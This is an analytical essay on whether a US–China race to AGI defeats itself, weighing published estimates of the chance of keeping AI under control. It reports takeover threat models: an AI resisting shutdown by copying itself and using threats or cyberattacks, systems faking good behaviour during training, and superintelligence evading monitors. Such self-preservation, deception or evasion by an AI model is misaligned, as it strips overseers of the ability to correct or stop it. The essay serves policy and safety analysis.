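# Whether Racing to AGI Defeats Itself Depends on the Chance of Keeping It Under Control

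## The reasoning that racers and their critics share

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all of them. In the national security debate, a race means developing either one as fast as possible to have it before a rival state, and accepting less time for safety work. The usual example is the United States and China. *Beyond the Space Race*, from the Stimson Center, notes that the US government titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the AI Race". *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers published by the research organization RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, predicts in its summary that the race will intensify.

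Loss of control means that the developer can no longer correct, constrain or shut down the system, whether the system seizes power or only keeps running after its developer has tried to switch it off. One way to keep control is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Another is to restrain the system from outside, even if its goals are wrong.

A decisive military advantage is a lead so large that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could resist or deter the state that holds it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for ASI to confer one. First, military capability would have to grow suddenly, because if it grew gradually, other states could keep up with projects of their own or attack the leader's project before it succeeded. Second, ASI would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear power could no longer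 credibly threaten to retaliate. These conditions are why the paper is about ASI rather than AGI. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case it would matter much less who had it first.

Other writers distinguish less sharply between AGI and ASI because they expect ASI to follow soon after AGI. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explains that this could happen because an AI as good at AI research as a laboratory's best people could be run in parallel as the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of researchers. He reports that some experts expect the interval between AGI and ASI to be a few months to a few years.

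### The argument, step by step

The case for racing begins with the claim that whoever builds ASI first may dominate everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a strong version of this claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would let a state find even the quietest nuclear submarines and destroy an adversary's deterrent before the adversary could use it.

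The next premise is that states put survival first, and that a state at the mercy of a rival is not secure even if the rival turns out to be kind. So if the rival might build ASI, and nothing reliable would stop it, the state can protect itself only by building ASI first. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because each side would fear that a few months of secret work by the other could decide the outcome permanently. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a 2026 version of the argument that reaches the same conclusion, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button," in order to argue against it.

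Building ASI first therefore protects a state only as long as the state can control it. This condition rarely needs stating for weapons such as warheads, because they do not act on their own. But an ASI able to overpower a nuclear state would need a great deal of autonomy. Bengio writes that whoever sets the system's goals could use its abilities against everyone else, or that the ASI itself "could be the controlling entity".

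Most of the dispute is about that proviso. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark, a critic of the race, tells readers who doubt that machines could take over to read the people who favor racing. He writes that they agree with him about the danger and "merely disagree in predicting that they will not lose control". Aschenbrenner's summary in *Situational Awareness* supports this. He describes reliable control of systems much smarter than humans as an unsolved but solvable technical problem, and he warns that things could easily go wrong during a rapid acceleration. Tegmark thinks a solution in time is highly unlikely if companies simply keep scaling. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist behind the website Keep the Future Human, predicts in the subtitle of an essay that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

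Without the proviso that ASI can be kept under control, the premises that supported racing support stopping. Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. The racer cannot answer him by stressing how powerful ASI would be, because losing control of a more powerful system would be worse.

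Racers and critics also disagree about treaties, and Katzke and Futerman adopt the premises about military advantage and state behavior only for the sake of argument. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but still hold that racing defeats itself. However, a critic can accept everything the racer believes about ASI and China and still give the opposite advice.

### A 10% risk against a 20% risk

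Katzke and Futerman give a numerical example in which the United States is about to build ASI. It believes it has a 90% chance of controlling the system with its existing safety techniques, which leaves a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it does not build, it sees a 20% chance that China will. A Chinese ASI would either escape control or give China a decisive military advantage, and the United States counts those outcomes as equally bad. Building therefore carries a 10% chance of a worst-case outcome, compared with 20% for holding back. A state that cares most about its own survival would build, despite the risk to humanity.

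If the state put its chance of losing control at 30% instead of 10%, a variation that is not in the paper, building would carry a 30% chance of disaster. Holding back would still carry 20%, so the state would hold back. It would fear China as much as before and think ASI just as powerful. Only its confidence in keeping control would have changed, from 90% to 70%. A state can therefore expect to keep control and still have good reason not to build.

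The example is simplified so that a state that builds ASI is certain to win and faces no further danger from China. It also leaves out the benefits of a controlled ASI, such as medicine and wealth. A Chinese ASI counts as a total loss whether or not China can control it, so China's chance of keeping control does not affect the result. That chance would matter to a government that thought life under Chinese dominance terrible but better than extinction. Katzke and Futerman quote an extreme version of this preference from the physicist Arthur Compton, who was discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. Compton would have accepted slavery under the Nazis rather than risk ending mankind.

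### Two meanings of "self-defeating"

A race can be self-defeating in two senses. It may leave the racer worse off than unilateral restraint, in which a state holds back whatever its rival does, or worse off than mutual restraint that was available, in which both states hold back. With the numbers above, racing is self-defeating in one sense but not the other.

| What the United States does | Chance of disaster if building carries a 10% risk | Chance of disaster if building carries a 30% risk |
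|---|---|---|
| Builds | 10% | 30% |
| Holds back alone | 20% | 20% |
| Holds back together with China | 0% | 0% |

At a 10% risk, racing is better for the United States than stopping alone, but worse than an agreement under which both countries stop. So critics who say the race is bad for both countries and racers who say the United States would be foolish to stop alone can both be right. The zeros in the bottom row are based on China keeping the agreement, but the United States is still safer inside it than outside as long as the chance that China cheats and reaches ASI stays below 10%.

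It is much harder to show that racing is worse than stopping unilaterally. The example puts the chance that China builds AGI at 20%, which is a low estimate, and racers think the chance is higher. Aschenbrenner, for instance, wants the United States to plan for "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". If the chance is 95% and the rest of the example stays the same, stopping unilaterally is better only if the American risk of losing control is above 95%, and few critics claim the risk is that high.

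The post quoted earlier, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, published by a philosophy teacher in August 2026, reaches a starker result with a simple model of two players. Catastrophe must be certain before a player prefers to hold back regardless of what the other does. The model assumes the rival's system is exactly as dangerous as one's own, so if the rival is building anyway, staying out removes none of the danger and gives up the chance of winning. A much lower risk is enough to make a player prefer keeping to a mutual pause. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that risk is 10%.

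This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. The post's author grants in the comments that if a losing project's system could cause one too, holding back regardless of what rivals do would make sense whenever the risk was above some level. Each extra project would then add its own danger, which a state could remove by staying out.

Katzke and Futerman use "self-defeating" in their subtitle, but they conclude only that states would prefer mutual restraint to racing. In their own example of 10% against 20%, racing is better than stopping unilaterally. Katja Grace (2026) comes closer to claiming that racing defeats itself when she writes in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly", though this is still weaker than saying it is clearly bad.

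### What a control estimate is conditional on

A control estimate is someone's probability that the first AGI or ASI stays under its developer's control, given conditions such as who builds it, how fast, and with how much safety work. A person can give quite different estimates for "if we race", "if the rival wins" and "if both slow down" without contradicting themselves, because the conditions differ.

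A state comparing racing with unilateral restraint needs to estimate how likely AGI is to stay under control if its own racing project builds it, how likely if a rival wins, and how likely the rival is to build it at all. To compare racing with mutual restraint, the state needs to estimate the chance of control if both sides slow down. An essay in TIME describes a common worry that if a safer laboratory pauses, the future may fall to a more reckless one, for example in China. Control may well be less likely if the rival wins, but that has no bearing on how likely it would be if neither side hurried.

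Racers' estimates of the chance of control also depend on the circumstances. Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of two years rather than two months "could easily make all the difference" to safety. The United States is the builder in both cases, so he is giving at least two estimates of the same country's chance of keeping AGI under control.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates how differences of this kind affect the risk of an AI takeover. Plan A is a strong international agreement that buys about ten years for safety work, and he puts the risk under it at 7%. In Plan C, the leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on the problem. Plan D is roughly the present situation, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place, and *The current bottleneck is political will* gives his estimate for it as about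 45%. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort and the risk reaches 75%. These figures are one researcher's tentative judgments, not measurements. Takeover is also narrower than loss of control, since a developer might be unable to shut down a system that never takes over. The figures therefore imply that the chance of keeping control is at most 93% under Plan A, 55% under Plan D and 25% under Plan E. Because the plans differ in political will and lead time, the estimates include no separate figure for a Chinese victory.

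A single unconditional figure hides these differences. Suppose someone accepts a risk of 45% under present conditions and 7% under an international agreement, ignores every other possibility, and gives the agreement a one in ten chance. The overall risk is then about 41%. That number can't help a government choose between racing and an agreement, because it already includes a guess about which will happen, and that is what the government would be deciding.

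### What "in time" means

Control methods have to be ready by the time AGI is, because a method that arrives a year later can't help anyone who has already lost control. Tegmark says his argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. He argues only that it will probably arrive before anyone solves the control problem. Bengio asks for safety research that produces solutions before the laboratories reach AGI.

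A person can believe that control is solvable and still have a low control estimate. Suppose researchers need five more years to find methods that work. They could then control a system that arrives in seven years but not one that arrives in three, although the problem is equally hard in both cases. The methods also have to be in use, because a developer who skips a known precaution when a rival is close behind is no better off than one who never had it.

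Aschenbrenner answers that a developer can get better assurance on safety by "cashing in" part of its lead, for example by pausing for six months during a rapid acceleration. A developer with a two-month lead could not pause that long and stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman warn that control methods also may not carry over when capability grows by orders of magnitude, and that a fast-improving system would leave very little time to develop new ones. If the step from AGI to ASI takes only months, a developer could have adequate methods when it reaches AGI but no longer have them by the end of the year.

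## The case for racing, if control is likely enough

A state that races needs some reason to believe it will still control the AGI it builds. Some advocates of racing think control is very likely. Others think it is uncertain, but more likely if their own side builds the system than if a rival does. Still others, including President Trump, do not see control as a problem. Each belief can support racing, but only given certain estimates of how likely control is.

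### Aschenbrenner's premises

Aschenbrenner's case for racing in *Situational Awareness* has four premises: superintelligence would decide the military balance, authoritarian states will try to get it, alignment is hard but solvable, and a healthy lead would give democracies time to solve it.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in. The American-led coalition, which he puts 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and between 20,000 and 50,000 dead. The coalition's advantages were fairly ordinary, such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated researchers could compress a century of military progress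 into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison supports only his claim about conventional forces. His claim that superintelligence would also defeat nuclear deterrence rests on forecasts about sensors, missile defense and swarms of tiny drones.

In 2024, he rated Chinese models as at best equal to those of second-tier American laboratories, but he still expected China to compete by building more and by stealing. China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100. He estimated that Huawei's version was two to three times worse for the money, but thought China could afford the difference. He worried more about electricity, because China had added roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

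The American advantage in algorithms might be worth a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but Aschenbrenner thought laboratory security was so poor that China could steal them. It could also steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and start from a finished AGI. If it then took fewer precautions than the United States, it could reach superintelligence first. His first recommendation was therefore to secure the laboratories, because the United States can't use its lead to work on safety if it has already lost that lead to theft.

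Aschenbrenner also gives a reason to treat a Chinese victory as a catastrophe even if China keeps control of its system. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might turn against them. A robotic army and police force would remove that check, so a ruler could hold power permanently. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know which values are right, so he wants societies to stay able to notice and correct their mistakes, which permanent rule would prevent. His objection is not just that American values are better. A reader who accepts this argument has grounds for counting Chinese dominance as nearly as bad as extinction, as Katzke and Futerman do in their example.

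Aschenbrenner objects to a treaty partly because of timing. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by cheating. An agreement to hold back from superintelligence would be more like an agreement to have no warheads at all, because a secret crash program could put a cheater far ahead. He expects an agreement to hold only after the race is decided, so he would offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference, and in return it would accept rules on safety and nonproliferation.

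### What Aschenbrenner says about the odds

He explains his view of control in another chapter of the series, *IIIc. Superalignment*. The chapter draws on a year of technical alignment work at OpenAI. At the time, developers steered their models mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model tries things, people rate the results, and training strengthens the behavior they rate highly. RLHF stops working once the raters can't judge the results. If a superhuman system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, no rater could tell whether the code contained a back door.

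Aschenbrenner's plan for getting past this point has two stages. Developers would first align systems somewhat smarter than people, using methods that he considers within reach:

- People can often judge work that they couldn't have produced, and AI assistants can direct them to the suspicious parts.
- Honesty that a model learns on easy questions may carry over to questions too hard for anyone to check. Aschenbrenner helped run experiments at OpenAI in which a small model supervised a larger one, and this closed some of the gap between them but not all of it.
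- Researchers can look for signs of lying inside a model, or read its reasoning for as long as it reasons in English.

Developers would then run millions of copies of these systems and have them do the alignment research for much smarter ones.

He sees "a pretty reasonable shot" that the plan will mostly work for systems somewhat smarter than people. He is "incredibly bullish" that the technical problem can be solved, because training often produces the behavior developers intended and because very few people have worked on the problem so far. He gives no odds for vastly superhuman systems, which he writes about with much more fear. It might take developers less than a year to go from systems that current methods can handle to systems that those methods can't. The first serious failure they saw might already be a catastrophe. They would also be relying on alignment research by AI systems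 whose honesty they couldn't confirm.

None of this is a numerical estimate, and his optimism is easy to overstate because both stages have to succeed. If "a pretty reasonable shot" means 70%, and the second stage also has a 70% chance of success if the first succeeds, the whole plan works 49% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, and they leave out his further defenses, which include computers cut off from outside networks and constant monitoring by other AI systems. He thinks such defenses would provide some margin for error, but that a true superintelligence could probably get around almost any of them.

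A solvable problem may still go unsolved, as the alignment researcher Jan Leike points out in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Aschenbrenner would probably agree. Aschenbrenner wrote that no laboratory had shown much willingness to give up anything valuable for safety, and he ended the chapter by saying, "We're counting way too much on luck here." He must therefore have put the chance of control lower on the path laboratories were actually on than under a well-run plan.

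He says that safety requires a lead, and that even a narrow win after a close race would probably be a "pyrrhic victory", so he doesn't think control is very likely however the race goes. His argument favors racing to open up a lead and then using part of it for safety. That depends on the chance of getting a healthy lead and the chance of control with one, and he estimates neither. If a healthy lead is out of reach, his account of a close race seems more like a reason to avoid such a race.

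Aschenbrenner ranks the risks instead of giving a number. He writes that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk", and explains in a note that he worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and unforeseen dangers. He adds that authoritarians might use superintelligence to rule for billions of years. This ranking could justify racing if the larger dangers came mainly from losing, but the race itself could also lead to new weapons and wars, and Aschenbrenner predicts that it will create strong incentives to strike first. Of the dangers he lists, only permanent authoritarian rule is clearly a reason to race.

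### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies use AI to secure military superiority. Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, reports that Amodei and RAND call it the "entente", while others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

Amodei has never treated control as settled. At the start of the 2024 essay he rejected the label "doomer", but wrote that most people underestimate how bad the risks could be. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he called it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. In a June 2026 essay he mentioned autonomous misbehavior by AI that "in extreme cases could even threaten humanity itself". He also believes the world would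 be in more danger if an authoritarian state led in AI. Anthropic made the same case in a 2026 paper on AI leadership, describing the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI as "among the greatest threats" to a successful transition.

"Better in our hands" can mean that democracies are more likely to keep control of the system, or that they would use a controlled system better. Much of Anthropic's argument is about use. Authoritarian governments have always been limited by their need for people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit. This is a strong reason to prefer a democratic winner, but it matters only if the winner keeps control. A 50% chance of control halves the expected benefit of having a better government in charge.

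Even if the United States is more likely than China to keep an ASI under control, that may not be enough to justify racing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States would have a 60% chance of controlling an ASI and China a 40% chance, and that the United States is certain to win if it races. If China is certain to build ASI when the United States holds back, racing cuts the risk of losing control from 60% to 40%. But if China has only a 50% chance of building it, holding back carries a 30% risk that China loses control of an ASI and a 20% risk that China has one under control. Racing still carries a 40% risk of losing control. A government that fears Chinese dominance as much as a loss of control will race, because 40% is less than the combined 50% risk of holding back, while a government that thinks losing control is far worse will hold back, because 30% is less than 40%. The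 coalition argument therefore depends on an estimate of what China would do, as well as a comparison of the two countries' chances of control.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Amodei's company, Anthropic, and wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (Mason, 2026) quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who still works there. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade above 10%. His figure doesn't distinguish between an American and a Chinese builder, or between a race and a slowdown, so it can't show whether a democratic lead makes the world safer.

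Amodei himself called for slower development that same month, but he still believed that pulling ahead would bring a military advantage. In an interview quoted in Business Day's *Trump criticises 'very negative forces' raising AI concerns* (2026), he said this advantage is so large that checks on cheating would have to be "ironclad", and that he didn't know whether such checks were possible.

### Falling behind as the greater danger

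When reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any." According to Mason, he said he was worried about what would happen if the United States failed to "win AI", and he estimated that it was about a year ahead of China. A few days later he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX", in a post quoted in NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity*.

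Taken literally, these remarks mean that the chance of an AI takeover is about zero. Trump supported this estimate by comparing the warnings to other "hoaxes", such as the investigation into his campaign's ties to Russia. He also wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The government could use that power to order a company to shut a system down, but the order wouldn't help if the company were no longer able to do so. If Trump is right that the risk is negligible, the danger of Chinese dominance easily justifies racing. But that argument depends on an estimate for which he has offered almost no evidence.

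House Speaker Mike Johnson, another Republican, opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. He wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that he doesn't see what they see in their laboratories. According to WYSO, he wrote that he would support a decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. Sacks thus accepts that whether to slow down depends on the risk, which he leaves to the companies to estimate. He also suspected their motives, because a company could face enormous liability if its product enabled a damaging cyberattack.

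Marc Thiessen's Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026) makes a fuller case. Thiessen argues that the real threat is that frightened Americans will stop developing AI and lose the race to China. He relies on Chris Brose, the president of the defense technology company Anduril, who argues that a country may never recover a lost lead in AI. Better AI helps to build better AI, so in Brose's view a country with weaker systems would also improve them more slowly. In the Cold War, by contrast, the United States could catch up in missiles by producing them faster.

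Brose's mechanism is weaker than it sounds. If a project's speed depends only on how good its AI already is, a project that starts six months behind will reach every level of ability six months after the leader, even though the gap in ability at any given moment will grow. The loss becomes permanent only if the leader uses those six months to stop its rival, or has other advantages such as more chips. A follower might also steal what it lacks, as Aschenbrenner fears China will.

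Self-improvement also makes control harder. Aschenbrenner thinks developers might have less than a year to replace methods that no longer work, because AI would be building better AI. Someone who believes Brose about the speed of improvement should therefore be more worried about control. Brose does say that people must be "as careful about it as humanly possible", but he adds that "we cannot slow down". Doing both is possible only if developers can take enough care at full speed. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win just as much, thinks they may have to stop for six months. That would use up half of the US lead if Trump's figure of one year is right.

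An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*, goes further than Brose. It describes AI as a technology that "can easily get out of control", but argues that the country is no longer in normal times, when it could limit such dangers. Anyone who accepts that the risk is this serious can justify racing only by showing that Chinese dominance is more likely than a loss of control, or would be worse. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises the same problem for those who think AI will outweigh every other source of national power. He agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should assume that Americans would still control a technology that powerful.

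Some people who describe China as the main danger have money at stake. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win the "AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* remarks that the race narrative serves their interests. Anduril also has a financial stake, since it sells AI-driven defense systems. These interests are a reason to check the claims carefully, but China might still be the greater danger.

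### Kreps on speed and uncertainty

The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed without claiming that anyone must win. In her chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, she argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states don't know how far their rivals have come or what they intend. Faster development would shorten that period. Uncertain states tend to assume the worst and build up their own capabilities, and they may be tempted to attack before they fall behind. She cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

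She thinks AGI itself could then help prevent wars. She sees it mainly as a tool for prediction and planning, which could simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect the rival's economy. States would keep their own systems but could agree on common ways to test them and present their results. If rival leaders worked from similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other.

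The argument depends on two assumptions, both of which Kreps states. The first is that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of uncertainty to shorten. Miles Brundage, in the next chapter of the same collection, predicts that AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short and hurrying will gain very little. The second assumption is that states can follow one another's progress through published test results, the amount of computing power in use and similar signs. Kreps admits that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it. Her nuclear example suggests that visibility matters more than speed, since both superpowers were building weapons quickly in those years and the crises still happened.

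Kreps considers several ways AGI might fail, such as making errors that build on one another or producing forecasts that governments trust too much. She recommends early testing and shared procedures for handling faults, but doesn't discuss a system that its developers can no longer correct or shut down. Her argument therefore depends on a high chance of keeping AGI under control, which she assumes without stating. A forecasting tool that had escaped control would be unlikely to reassure anyone, and a rival might reasonably attack to stop it.

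She also wants states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon for whoever builds it first, which is hard to combine with a race to win. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to protect its laboratories so that China can't catch up. A government could partly follow both by keeping its model weights secret while publishing test results. But if the results showed that it was about to gain a decisive military advantage, its rivals would be less uncertain and have more reason to strike.

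## The case against racing, if the winner cannot control what it builds

Many critics of racing agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could overpower any rival, but they deny that the state that built it would be the one using that power. If the state lost control, the system's abilities would serve whatever goals it happened to have, and they would work as well against the American government as against the Chinese one.

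Bengio explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. A system with almost any long-term goal is more likely to reach it if it keeps running, so it has a reason to protect itself even if nobody gave it that aim. To avoid being switched off, it could copy itself to computers around the world and use persuasion, threats or cyberattacks on the people who might stop it. Bengio warns that it might try to eliminate humans once robotic factories had made it less dependent on them.

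Critics of racing differ widely on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AGI. Some think it is almost certain, while others think only that the risk is too high to take.

### Why Tegmark expects control to come too late

Tegmark says nobody would win the race, because developers are approaching AGI faster than researchers are learning to control it. In 2024, he recalled that a decade earlier most AI researchers had thought something as advanced as GPT-4 was decades away. He thinks developers can build thinking machines without first understanding how a brain works, just as engineers built airplanes long before anyone could build a mechanical bird.

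He sees two ways for people to stay in charge. Developers could find a way, such as mathematical proof, to constrain a system much smarter than they are. Or they could give the system goals that suit humanity and make sure it keeps them while it improves itself far beyond human ability. He thinks developers are not close to doing either. Most of what companies call alignment trains a model not to say harmful things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. Nobody can yet measure a language model's goals, or even define them properly, so a developer can't easily tell whether training has changed the model's goals or only what it says.

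Tegmark also thinks the first AGI will probably combine a language model with long-term memory, databases, programming tools and other software. He describes research on controlling such combinations as extremely primitive. He says the leading companies spend far less on control than on making their systems more capable, and that many of their safety staff have resigned in protest at these priorities.

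These reasons show that control was unsolved in 2024 and that an AI's good behavior is weak evidence of good goals, but they don't show that its goals are bad. Tegmark's conclusion that a solution in time is "highly unlikely" is a forecast based on his knowledge of the field, where his MIT research group has worked since 2017. Aschenbrenner is more hopeful mainly because he expects AI systems to do much of the remaining research, a plan Tegmark doesn't discuss in his essay.

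Tegmark recommends that each country set safety standards that keep AGI from being developed or sold until its developers can show that they control it. He doesn't make this conditional on a treaty. Replying to a reader, he wrote that the United States and China would each hold back out of national self-interest, and could then press other countries to do the same.

Katzke and Futerman's example implies that a state should hold back without a treaty only if it is more likely to lose control of its own AGI than its rival is to build one. Tegmark considers keeping control "highly unlikely," which seems to meet that condition unless China is almost certain to build AGI. He argues that China wouldn't build it, because its leaders would see the same danger. His recommendation therefore depends on both governments sharing his estimate, but Trump has called the danger a hoax.

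### Aguirre, Yudkowsky and Soares

Tegmark's argument is about timing, so a few more decades of research might answer it, but Anthony Aguirre's is harder to answer that way. His essay *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025, calls for blocking the development of both AGI and superintelligence and building something else instead. His later essay *Control Inversion* warns that increasingly capable systems will absorb human power. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, wrote in *Import AI 435* (2025) that *Control Inversion* "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety".

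Aguirre's reasons concern the speed, complexity and autonomy of such systems. If a system works fifty times as fast as people do, it does almost a year's worth of human work in the week a committee takes to review one decision. If it has to wait for every review, most of the benefit of its speed is lost. The decisions may also be too complex for the committee to follow, in which case it has to rely on the system's own account of them. And an autonomous agent that works toward a goal for months will make many choices that nobody foresaw when they set the goal.

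People can lose power to a system even if it is trying to obey them. A general whose forces depend on an ASI, for example, would still give the orders, but he would be choosing among plans he can't evaluate. He would also have to choose quickly if the enemy's system acts without waiting for human approval. Better alignment would make the plans more likely to serve his aims, but he still couldn't judge them himself.

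Advocates of racing could answer that other AI systems can do the checking, as Aschenbrenner proposes. A monitoring system could keep up with a superintelligence's speed and might understand its plans, but people would then have to trust the monitor. People do sometimes control things they can't follow in detail. Shareholders, for example, can dismiss a manager whose work they don't understand, but this works partly because courts and police will enforce the dismissal. A superintelligence capable of defeating armies might not be subject to such enforcement. If Aguirre is right, the chance of controlling a superintelligence is very low however long developers take, so a slower race would only postpone the loss of control. He therefore recommends not building one.

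Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the most extreme position in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think developers using anything like present methods will almost certainly fail to control what they build. One of their reasons is that training rewards what a system does, whatever its motives, so a system with goals of its own could behave well throughout training and very differently afterward.

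If AGI will almost certainly escape its builder's control, it no longer matters whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it, and Amodei's reason for preferring a democracy no longer applies. By holding back, a state avoids causing a disaster and faces one only if someone else builds AGI. But its restraint would not protect anyone from a system built by another country, so Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban.

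Their claim that it doesn't matter which country builds AGI first holds only if loss of control is nearly certain. If a democracy had a 15% chance of keeping control and a dictatorship 5%, it would matter who was first, at least to someone sure that one of them would build it. An international ban can be justified even if loss of control is much less likely. As the earlier example of a 10% risk showed, a state can prefer mutual restraint even when it expects to keep control of its own system.

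### A case that needs only a substantial risk

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They at first grant four assumptions used to support racing: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it would bring a decisive advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and a rival is racing or likely to race. They question some of these later, but their argument about risk doesn't depend on rejecting any of them.

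They claim that there are several credible ways AGI could cause a catastrophe, meaning at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, though they don't claim that loss of control is likely. They argue that solving alignment would remove only one of these risks, a takeover by a misaligned AGI. People might still gradually hand over power to systems that do exactly what each user asks, because any company or government that refused would fall behind its competitors. Rapid change might also disrupt one institution after another until society could no longer recover. They also list preventive war and the deliberate misuse of AGI.

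Several modest risks can add up to a large one. If three independent dangers each had a 10% chance, at least one would occur about 27% of the time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that some of these dangers remain once the first AGI is running safely, since a later, more powerful system might be misaligned, or someone might misuse it. A state could therefore win the race, control its first AGI and still face most of the risk.

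The case against racing also draws on a simple model of safety from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer's most capable system stays below the level of capability the developer can handle. Tests can show when the developer is getting close to that level, but the warning is useful only if the developer can then stop, which is hard for a racer. Much of safety research consists of such tests, so a racer gets less protection from it than the amount of research would suggest.

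The strongest objection to racing is that winning would be worth most when the winner was least likely to stay in control. Many supporters of racing expect a sudden leap in ability once AI systems can improve AI, and such a leap is the most plausible way for one state to get far ahead. But a state has a decisive advantage only while it controls the leading systems, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very rapid improvement makes losing control more likely.

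To show how this changes the decision, they give each outcome a score. Only the order of the scores matters, not their size.

| Outcome for a state | Score as racers see it | Score after their arguments |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the racers' scores, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. With the revised scores, it is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each state does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is racing or holding back.

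This change depends mostly on factors other than the risk of losing control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use that risk to lower the score for a race between both states from 2 to 1, but this alone would leave racing the better choice whatever the other state does. The trust dilemma appears only after they also lower the score for racing alone, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and raise the score for mutual restraint, because cooperation has benefits of its own. Yet a state that races alone can also lose control, so there is a good case for lowering that score because of the risk too.

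A higher risk could change the result again. If a race between both states were worse than letting the rival dominate, the race would score below 0, and holding back would be better whatever the rival did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that human extinction may be worse than a rival's victory, but leave this out of their scores. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, a case they consider unrealistic because a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

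They recommend cooperation, which could range from joint safety research and compulsory testing to an agreement not to build AGI for now. States would need ways to verify that others were complying, and penalties strong enough to deter cheating. The authors admit that few concrete proposals for such penalties exist. They are less sure about a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, under which states would deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. If projects became too secure to sabotage, the only remaining threat might be to fire missiles at data centers.

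Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't estimate the chance of keeping AGI under control. Their recommendation doesn't depend on that chance being low, provided that the rival is unlikely to break an agreement and build AGI first.

### The third danger in a race

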